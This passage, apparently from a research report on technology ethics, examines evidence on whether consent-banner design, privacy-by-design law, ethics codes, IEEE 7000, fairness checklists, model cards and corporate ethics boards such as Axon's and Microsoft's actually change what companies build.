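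The typical cookie banner does badly by the criteria for informed consent behind the Mozilla cookie sidebar. It discloses something, but it steers the choice and keeps interrupting people. A regulator who checked only whether a site had a banner would count it as a success despite these problems.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured how much the design of a consent banner affects people's choices. They paid 563 Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' own banners with one of six versions, chosen at random for each person and site. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the websites wherever it could, so the choices had consequences.

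When a neutral banner showed the accept, reject and settings options on the first screen, people accepted all cookies 61 per cent of the time during their ordinary browsing and rejected them all 14 per cent of the time. Most of the rest closed the window. Hiding the "reject all" button behind the settings cut the rejection rate by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned websites, where more people rejected cookies to begin with, the drop was 17.8 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much smaller effects.

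About 52 per cent of participants thought that closing the window rejected the cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance, so they can record consent from people who meant to refuse.

Many people take whichever option gets a consent banner out of the way, and on the neutral American banner accepting took a single click. Its high acceptance rate may therefore not show that most people are willing to be tracked. In an earlier field experiment for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the notices on a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking if sites asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked.

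Farronato and colleagues also estimated what would happen if people chose once, in their browser, and every website applied that choice. They modeled people's preferences from the experiment, using participants' incomes to value their time, but did not test a browser setting. By this estimate, a single browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than the best possible banner. The gain comes mostly from saved time, since people spent about seven seconds on each banner and visited about 53 sites a week.

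The same model shows why the dollar figure is a poor measure of privacy. A browser that accepted all tracking without offering a choice would also beat the best banner by almost $3 a week on average. The roughly one in six people who strongly dislike tracking would be worse off, but in the average, the time everyone else saves outweighs their loss. A more reliable finding is that making a choice once takes much less effort than making it 53 times a week. A browser setting could make that possible if the law required websites to obey it. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) considers whether the American signal could serve this purpose in Europe.

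### Contact tracing on phones

The designs described so far rely on companies keeping their promises. Cranor and Sarah Spiekermann call this privacy by policy, and contrast it with privacy by architecture, in which the system never collects the data that someone might misuse. The best-known large-scale test of privacy by architecture came in spring 2020, when governments wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19.

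A group of mostly European academics published a design called DP-3T in early April. Each phone uses Bluetooth to broadcast a random-looking code that changes every few minutes, and stores the codes it receives from other phones. If the owner tests positive, the phone uploads the information needed to recreate the codes it sent. Other phones download this information and check for matches among the codes they have stored. The server's operator can tell that somebody was infected, but not whom they met. In the centralised designs that France and, at first, Britain preferred, a health authority's server did the matching, so the authority could learn more about how the disease was spreading.

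Apple and Google announced a joint system on 10 April that worked on the same principle as DP-3T, and they released it in May. They allowed only public health authorities to use it and barred apps built on it from collecting location data. Governments were free to build something else, but iPhones restrict how apps use Bluetooth in the background. A centralised app that Britain tested on the Isle of Wight detected only about 4 per cent of iPhones. The British government abandoned the app in June and adopted the Apple and Google system. Germany had already given up its centralised plan in April.

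It is hard to say how much of this to credit to DP-3T. The companies announced their system about a week after the academics published, so they must already have been working on it, and several American groups had come up with similar designs. The companies might well have built much the same system without DP-3T. DP-3T more clearly influenced the public debate in Europe, where hundreds of academics signed a letter in favour of decentralised designs, and the Swiss app, which its members helped build.

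Privacy did not stop the apps from being useful. In *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021), Wymant and colleagues studied the app for England and Wales, which about 28 per cent of the population used regularly. They estimated that it prevented 284,000 infections between September and December 2020 using one method and 594,000 using another, which compared similar areas with different levels of use. Neither estimate came from a randomised trial, and people in areas with more users may have been more careful in other ways. The study also can't show whether a centralised app would have prevented more infections or fewer, since Britain never ran a working one alongside it.

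The design hampered public health work because officials could not see who had received a warning. They could not telephone those people or use the contacts to find where an outbreak had started. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked infected people to upload a list of the places they had checked into. An elected government wanted the feature, which might have helped to trace outbreaks in pubs and restaurants, but the two companies could overrule it under the same rule that protected users from their government.

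Singapore's experience suggests what DP-3T's design prevented. Singapore's government held the key that linked the codes on people's phones to their identities, and it had assured the public that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this to serious crimes. Under DP-3T nobody would have held such a key, so the police could not have obtained it. But strong privacy was evidently not necessary for high use, since nearly 80 per cent of Singapore's residents were already using the app or a small device that did the same job, partly because the government planned to require one or the other for entering many public places.

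### The UK Children's Code

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, applies privacy by design to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Its 15 standards include requirements that children's settings be highly private and location tracking be off by default, unless the service can show a compelling reason for a different default. Services must also not nudge children into weakening their own protection. The Code came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply.

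Steve Wood, in *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The average was about 16 a year, but the companies announced 42 in 2021, the busiest year, when the Code's grace period ended. In August 2021, YouTube made teenagers' uploads private by default and turned off autoplay for them, and TikTok said it would stop sending notifications to younger teenagers after 9 p.m.

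The Code should not be credited with all 42, because American politicians were pressing the same companies over children's safety that year, and the EU and Ireland were working on their own rules. Wood counted announcements, so a new default for millions of teenagers counts the same as a small addition to the parental controls. He had also been a deputy head of the regulator that wrote the Code, so he knows it unusually well and has some interest in its success.

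The companies made many of the changes worldwide, so there is no unaffected group of countries to compare against. Some details still suggest that the law had an effect. When Instagram began making new teenagers' accounts private in July 2021, the change covered users under 16 in most places but under 18 in certain countries. A company responding only to public opinion would have had little reason to vary the age by country. The changes most plausibly due to the law are those like YouTube's new defaults, which matched a particular standard and came just before the deadline. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 128 changes meet both conditions.

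Fines played little part in the changes of 2021, because the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not issued any under the Code. It can't fine a company for breaking the Code itself, but it uses the Code to judge whether the company has broken data protection law. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million, but for events before the Code came into force. In March 2025 it opened investigations into TikTok, Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur. In February 2026 it fined Imgur's owner about £250,000 and Reddit about £14.5 million, both mainly for handling young children's data without adequate age checks.

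In September 2025, a few weeks after the regulator told Imgur's owner that it intended to impose a fine, the company made the most drastic product change of all by blocking everyone in the UK. This stopped British children from giving the site their data, but it also stopped adults from using it.

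## Do ethics codes, checklists and standards change what engineers build?

Privacy law changed products most where it named a setting that a regulator could check. Many ethical questions in software have no such rule, so engineers may have only written aids, such as professional codes, checklists or technical standards. Many such aids exist. *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (Chivukula, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 63 methods, but it studied how they are written, not what happens when designers use them. Research on use is scarcer, and it suggests that some aids help people think of more problems but contains very little evidence that a released product changed as a result.

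### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

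Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, many based on questions that programmers had posted online. In one, the developer could copy the company's work to a personal drive to finish it at home, or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The ethics code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals.

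The study could have missed a fairly large effect. If half of the professionals without the code chose a particular answer, about three-quarters of those with it would have had to choose the same answer for a comparison of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Correcting for 11 separate tests lowers that chance further. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of the others. That may be a real effect, but a gap of that size will quite often appear by chance among 11 questions.

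The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. Participants reported only what they would do, with nothing at stake. A code may also be useful in ways that a questionnaire can't measure. For example, an engineer whose manager asks for software that cheats an emissions test can cite the code as a reason to refuse. In other fields, several experiments found that people who had a code made fewer unethical choices, while others found no effect.

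One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and 19 students mentioned the scandal afterwards. None of the 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes do. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so testing this would take another randomised experiment.

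### From values to ranked requirements in IEEE 7000

Engineers who follow the ACM code have to work out what a principle such as avoiding harm means for their own product. IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, divides that work into stages. IEEE approved it in June 2021, according to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the procedure. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and she and her colleagues call the approach value-based engineering.

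A team first describes the planned system, the setting in which people will use it, and the outside services it depends on. It then asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. What benefits and harms would result if the system were widely used (utilitarianism)? How would it affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which of the team members' own principles does it put at risk (duty ethics)? Where the local culture has a different ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on that tradition.

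Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams not to start from a ready-made list of values. In a class exercise, students considered a fashion shop that wanted to track older customers' location indoors. Students who had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue, while those who talked to customers at the shop reported "helpfulness", because the customers would give up their location for quick service.

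The team next groups the answers under a few core values and notes what each one involves. Privacy, for example, might include informed consent and a ban on selling the data. The team also draws on law and philosophy to add what stakeholders missed, since few customers could list their rights under the GDPR. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values by seven criteria, including whether the system uses people merely as a means, whether the leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking, and whether it fits the organisation's business mission. They also take existing ethical guidelines into account, so privacy might still rank above helpfulness.

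Each part of a core value then becomes a requirement that someone can test. For informed consent, the requirement might be that a layperson can find the information instantly and understand it. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software, since a help button is no use unless the shop employs enough staff to respond. For each technical requirement, engineers list the threats that could stop the system from meeting it and design a control against each threat. If health or security is at stake, they also assess how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. A numbered record called the value register links each control to the value behind it.

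This gives teams a way to rank values, which critics say value sensitive design (VSD) lacks. But the company's leaders heavily influence the ranking, and the criteria leave much to their judgement. The value register is more clearly an advance because, if companies published it, outsiders would have the written record they need to attribute a change to a method.

### More ideas on paper

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three moral questions with product roadmapping, a common way for companies to plan which features to add and when. They had 71 information systems students, working alone or in teams, plan a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The telemedicine service was a real start-up's product. All the students made a roadmap first and answered the moral questions later.

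The roadmaps produced an average of about five ideas related to values, and the moral questions added about 18 more, not counting repeats. The roadmaps listed no possible harms, while the moral questions turned up about ten per student or team, such as exhausted couriers or a teddy bear that held back a child's creativity.

The instructions probably explain much of this. Students had to consider technology, competitors and customers' needs for the roadmap, but list harms for the ethical task. By then, they had also received six more hours of teaching and already knew the product. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that the fixed order is a problem and discarded repeated ideas to reduce it, but that doesn't remove the benefit of practice. A fairer test would give a second group the same extra time and a plain instruction to list what could go wrong and for whom. If that group also found ten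 harms, companies could use the plain instruction and leave out the moral philosophy.

Nobody rated how useful the ideas were or built any of the products. Although the moral questions produced more ideas, only about 1 per cent of those ideas concerned the environment.

A second experiment suggests that values can be hard to turn into features. In *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Spiekermann supervised, Winkler asked 293 people what the makers of a navigation app should never forget, and randomly varied whether the question was about goals, needs, user requirements or one of two definitions of values. Answers based on the definition in IEEE 7000 contained fewer functional requirements (things the app should do) than answers about goals or user requirements. The participants had only a short definition, without the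 three moral questions, so this was not a test of the whole standard. Winkler also points out that a proper comparison would require building the same software under different frameworks, which nobody has done.

### Has anyone released a product built this way?

WU Vienna, Spiekermann's university, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that BMW and UNICEF have successfully tested the standard and that the City of Vienna included it in its strategy for 2023. The account gives no example of a change to a car, an app or a city service.

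Two earlier cases offer a little more detail. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 ways the platform could damage values and 63 ways it could promote them. But the company had already settled its business purpose, and Spiekermann and Winkler report that its managers were reluctant to change it. In the other case, the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the approach would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would "definitely use it again". His comments are encouraging because he has a product to run, but they describe how a team works and not what its users received.

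The most recent case is a business system with an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a manager at the consultancy msg Plaut says workshops helped identify risks early and build trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. The client valued the chance to raise its worries. The system was still in development when the manager was interviewed. Once it is in use, someone could check whether a function the works council opposed was left out of the assistant.

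No published account seems to name a feature that reached users because of IEEE 7000. The standard is only five years old, though, and such features may exist without any public record.

### The EU's procedure for funded research

Dainow and Brey's ethics by design guidance starts from fixed principles instead of stakeholders' answers. It divides a project into six stages: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting and preparing data, detailed development, and testing. Each stage has its own ethical tasks. Researchers first check that the project's aim is compatible with the principles, because later safeguards can do little to fix a system whose purpose is to manipulate people. They look for bias when they prepare the data, and at the end they test the system against its ethical requirements as well as its technical ones.

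Applicants for EU research money also assess the ethical issues in their own proposals. Outside experts can review these assessments and attach conditions to the grant. This gives the EU leverage that the IEEE lacks, even though the ethics by design procedure is optional.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the procedure changes what projects build. Comparing projects that follow it with those that don't would be misleading, because careful teams are more likely to volunteer for it. The European Commission could instead take projects where reviewers demanded changes and compare the original proposal with the system the team delivered. Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about products on the market, since many research projects end with a prototype.

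### Fairness checklists and toolkits

Even in aviation and surgery, where checklists earned their good reputation, pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and missed critical steps, and surgeons at first refused to use checklists at all. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, tried to avoid these problems by designing an AI fairness checklist with the people who might use it. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops where participants marked the items their own team would find easy or difficult. The draft checklist had six to fourteen items for each of six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch.

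Fairness work at these companies often depended on a few passionate individuals and followed no set process. Participants thought a checklist could give them some backing if it fit the team's existing routine and the company's culture supported it. The study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted, but it did not follow a team afterwards to see whether the checklist changed a product.

Even a checklist designed this way can be too general. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, therefore examines how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own work. Adaptation should make the questions more relevant, but it also lets a team remove the awkward ones.

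Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure, for instance, whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues had practitioners think aloud while using these toolkits, then ran a survey. They concluded that the toolkits needed to do more to help practitioners relate fairness to a particular product and discuss it with colleagues. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) later found that practitioners were going beyond their job descriptions to do this work themselves, explaining abstract fairness concepts to people in other roles.

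In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined the texts of 27 AI ethics toolkits and found little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. An engineer might learn how to measure a model's bias but not what to do if a manager wants to release the model anyway.

### How completely do developers fill in model cards?

Companies usually keep completed checklists private, but developers publish model cards, so outsiders can count what is missing from them. A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended use, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, provides a template.

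The largest recent count is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face. It found a licence for 73 per cent of them and the training datasets for 39 per cent, but technical limitations for only 17 per cent and a safety risk assessment for 10 per cent. It found energy consumption figures for only 19 models.

These figures may be too low. The same count found no model with a statement of intended use, probably because of how the software searched. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites one such statement in the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some information is also in the wrong place. When four annotators checked 500 models by hand for *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), they needed a separate category for details that a reader would have to look for elsewhere, such as in a linked research paper.

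Smaller studies show the same imbalance. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations, bias or safety testing, but few went into any depth. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, examined 80 widely used language model projects and found that they covered technical details well, but not social risks or ways to report problems. Medical and legal projects did better on risks than most, perhaps because those fields are regulated, but even they covered technical details more fully.

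Popular models may have better model cards. *Learning From the Best* reports that a keyword search found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular models' cards. The sample is small, and a single careless sentence can contain a keyword. Popular models also tend to come from organisations with more staff, so good documentation may not be what makes them popular. Liang and colleagues, who analysed about 32,000 cards, tried to test whether documentation affects popularity by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads tended to rise afterwards, but only moderately.

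Yang and colleagues propose a fuller card, based on VSD, with a score that shows when each part is complete enough. In a pilot study with 23 people, participants preferred it to the originals in over 90 per cent of their comparisons. But the score gives more weight to items that many projects already report, so the pass mark is lower for the subjects that developers now neglect. A developer can also use a full card to warn employers that a hiring model may be biased against older applicants, but the warning does not change the model.

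### Why the effects are weak

Vague values could explain the result of the ACM experiment, because a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify which of two reasonable actions a developer should choose. Vagueness is a weaker explanation for the telemedicine company, where managers resisted changing their plans even though engineers using IEEE 7000 turn values into testable requirements.

Lack of time better explains why elaborate methods go unused than why simple ones do. Winkler thinks the planning and documentation in IEEE 7000 may conflict with agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles. Winkler knew of no proposal for combining the two. Writing a paragraph on a model's known limitations takes much less time, yet most developers seem to leave it out.

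Skills are also scarce. Under IEEE 7000, a "value lead" guides the work and needs to understand engineering, management and ethics, and Winkler asks where companies would find such a person. Training could help. WU Vienna says 43 people earned a certificate in the method within nine months of its launch. But training wouldn't have helped much at the telemedicine company, where the students had already found the problems.

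The evidence best fits the explanation that practitioners lack the authority and incentives to act on ethics guidance. Madaio and colleagues observe that ethical AI development usually involves decisions that no practitioner can make alone, and *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) warns that people may not use tools that conflict with their organisation's incentives. Incentives would also explain the pattern in the model cards, since a licence and a list of computing requirements help people to adopt a model, while a list of its risks may put them off. Still, most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who may find it easier to blame their managers than themselves. A company could test the explanation by giving 40 teams the same checklist and assigning half of them an ethics lead who can postpone a release.

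The aids that people did use were mostly small additions to work already under way. Google's GenderMag walkthrough took an afternoon and examined a single feature that the team was about to rewrite. Surgical checklists worked better when staff helped to design them and the items matched their roles. In each case, the people who found a problem could usually fix it themselves, and the fix cost their employer little or even made the product more attractive. These examples don't cover the harder cases, in which the ethical choice would lose the company money. None of the published studies of these codes, checklists and standards seems to document a company giving up a profitable feature because of one.

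## What have ethics teams and advisory boards changed inside companies?

Since about 2018, large technology companies have hired ethics staff and recruited outside advisers to deal with problems that people can identify with a checklist but not resolve with one. Companies changed some products, and never sold a few others, after these staff or advisers objected. In the best-documented cases, though, an executive made the decision and could have ignored the objections, and several companies later dismissed the staff or reversed their decisions.

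### What ethics staff say about their work

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called these employees "ethics owners", because companies say that the person responsible for a project across departments "owns" it. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out troubling clients. But another said that an argument over whether to accept a client had mostly concerned "the mechanics and politics", and a colleague in the industry said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. By that reasoning, ethics staff have a weaker argument against a harmful product if its victims are unlikely to sue.

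Many people did ethics work without having an official role in it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered on top of their official duties, and 14 worked alone. Most said their organisation acted only when it feared the press or a regulator, and some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. In several companies, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for use. Creating a team changed the organisation, but it does not show that the models changed.

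*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on ethics. Their coworkers were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the time and money, and vice-presidents had nothing to gain by holding up someone else's product. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

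Performance targets were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing the feature down. He never saw anyone find such proof. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisation hurts ethics staff more than most employees, since they rely on persuading people they know.

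These studies help explain why advice fails, but they can't show how often. Interviewees described their own work, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Such agreements would often cover people who had stopped a dangerous product as well as those who had tried and failed.

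The work has become more formal since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found dedicated ethics jobs, regular fairness tests and documentation that counted towards employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, mention that companies gave this work low priority. Only two of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment, so there is little basis for saying that the new jobs and tests improved any product. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the subject and some stake in it.

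### What happens when an engineer objects

Engineers without an ethics title also raise concerns. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) drew on 115 survey responses and interviews with 21 of the respondents. It found that the outcome of raising a concern depended on how much of the business the concern called into question.

An engineer who noticed a possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an immediate investigation because there had recently been several serious crane accidents. Another case involved a programmer whose software would round down the coordinates of a property and so wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" in borderline cases, but the client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday loan company saw no point in raising his concern because the only remedy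 was to close the business.

Some objections succeeded. An engineer on hospital software refused to help rush out an update that might harm patients and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would be biased or used for surveillance, so he persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team did not have enough staff for the harder task, so anyone who read the project's files would not learn of his ethical concerns.

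Refusing work has less effect when someone else can do it. One survey respondent turned down a contract, then regretted it because the company hired someone else, whereas he could have taken the job and done it badly. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a designer who, with a colleague, objected in 2018 to helping a client that was involved in harming migrant families. A senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company brought in an outside contractor. By contrast, when a contractor in Widder and colleagues' study resigned, his client cancelled the project, apparently because the resignation made the consulting firm look unable to manage it.

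Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to report, so they can't say how common these outcomes are. A larger survey suggests that outright refusal is unusual. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that, of 421 developers questioned in 2024, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". That phrase could cover some defensible security features, but people usually try to look principled in surveys, so the true figure may be higher. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), from the same two Norwegian institutions, found in *A New Digital Divide?* that developers in Silicon Valley often face ethical dilemmas and pressure from above.

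### Values levers

Employees with little power can still make a subject hard to avoid. Katie Shilton, an information scientist, studied a Californian university laboratory that built phone software for collecting data on people's movements and surroundings. In a 2013 article, she used the term "values levers" for routine practices that led the engineers to discuss values as part of their job. One was testing the software on themselves. Seeing their own movements recorded gave engineers a reason to ask how long the system should keep the data. Others included working with people from different fields and obtaining permission from the university board that reviews research on human subjects. Shilton took part as an advocate for values, so she was partly assessing her own influence.

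A lever starts a conversation, but someone then has to act on it. The laboratory's engineers could act because they controlled the design and had no sales target. Shilton and Daniel Greene later read online forums for app developers and found a lever that also works on commercial products. Apple's review of new iPhone apps often set off discussions of privacy, and the developers had a strong reason to care because Apple could keep an app out of its store.

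In research published in 2021, Wong described "soft resistance" among user experience designers, who shape what people see and do in a product. They argued for a value as part of good user research, tied it to a business goal, or added a question about harm to an exercise their team already did. Similarly, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

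This is probably the best approach for someone who cannot give orders, and it suits problems whose solution also improves the product. It is much less useful against a product that works well but should not exist. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) points out that ethics reviews often begin long after a senior manager has agreed to build a system for a particular client. The designer can still improve the system at that stage, but the manager has already made the most important decision, which is whether to build it.

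### Axon's ethics board

Axon, formerly Taser, sells stun guns and body cameras to police. It says more than 95 per cent of American state and local police agencies use its technology. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

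There is fairly good evidence that the board influenced that decision, because it gave specific advice in public and the company followed it. But the technical limitations might have delayed the product on their own. Microsoft had announced a few months earlier that it had refused to supply face recognition for police body cameras in California, and that autumn the state banned police from using it in body cameras for three years. Without the board, Axon would probably still have waited, though perhaps not for as long or in every market.

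Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence plate readers. The withdrawal is the stronger example, since Axon had already built the tool.

In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police in the trial would have used the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones for schools and other public places, where they would work alongside surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use. Its members begged him to wait, and nine of the 12 resigned four days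 after the announcement. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the company had stopped the project.

The board's private vote had no visible effect. Axon paused the drone project within days of the board's public collapse and the bad press that came with it. Axon gave up little by pausing, because the drone was nowhere near ready for sale. The members who resigned lost their leverage over the company, since they could not use resignation as pressure again.

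The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes what the company did next. In September 2022 Axon created a new advisory council. An Axon executive leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, Axon's website had no reports from the council and no longer had the old board's reports. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone by then, but said it was still exploring the idea.

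Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers in the Canadian city would be the first in the world to test it on Axon's body cameras. The cameras compare the faces of people near the officer with a list of 6,341 people the police have flagged. During the test, the system does not alert the officer to a match, and the police say they delete images that match nobody on the list. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that the police went ahead without approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner. The trial was still under way in April 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

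Smith told the Associated Press that this was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, the Daily Herald reported. The people walking past the officers did not volunteer for a study, even if it was not a product launch. Smith could fairly argue that the technology has improved since 2019, when the board objected to it partly because it considered it unreliable. The old board could have examined the new accuracy figures and published its opinion. Barry Friedman, its former chair, now has to take his objections to reporters. He told them he worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough debate, testing or outside scrutiny.

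### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft reviews planned systems internally, through its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019. Employees must report any planned system that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Reviewers can attach conditions or advise against the project, and the hardest cases go to senior executives. Microsoft says staff had submitted more than 900 cases by the end of 2023. It does not seem to have published how many it turned down, so the count is evidence only that employees use the process.

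A few results are public. One review covered Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice. Microsoft restricted it to customers and uses it had approved, and required the speaker's consent. This launch decision let the product go on sale while reducing the number of people who could use it to impersonate someone.

In June 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing emotion recognition from Face, a service that other companies build into their own software. The feature was supposed to tell from a photograph whether someone was happy, angry or afraid. Microsoft closed it to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. It also withdrew the service's estimates of age and gender. Microsoft said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are or on whether a face reveals them in the same way across cultures. It kept the technology for limited purposes such as Seeing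 AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

No law required Microsoft to withdraw its emotion recognition feature. The EU had proposed rules for the technology in 2021, but its ban on using it in workplaces and schools took effect only in 2025. Competition didn't force the change either, since Amazon kept selling a similar feature. Microsoft announced the withdrawal together with a new version of its internal standard, which requires systems to be fit for their stated purpose, so the internal process is a plausible cause. But psychologists had been attacking the science for years, and a product manager might have dropped a feature that did not work even without an ethics process. Microsoft has not said how much the feature earned, which would help show whether the company gave up anything it wanted to keep.

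### What stayed after the teams closed

Nine months after that announcement, Microsoft closed a different group, Ethics and Society, which had helped product teams apply the company's principles. The group had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts Microsoft's defence that people from the central team had moved into the product teams. This could be an improvement, because ethics staff often complain that they are brought in too late, but a specialist who reports to a product manager also depends on that manager for a promotion.

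The team's last known dispute was over Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text. Its members warned that the tool could copy living artists' styles and suggested blocking the artists' names. Former employees told the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without doing this. Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the warning. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI and removed the emotion feature on schedule in June 2023, three months after closing Ethics and Society.

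Twitter's ethics team had a clearer effect. In 2020 users noticed that the timeline's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The team, which Rumman Chowdhury led from early 2021, tested the software and found that it favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points, and women over men by 8. Twitter stopped cropping most single photographs on phones in May 2021. Chowdhury, who had co-written the interview study with Rakova, concluded that it was best to let people decide how to crop a picture.

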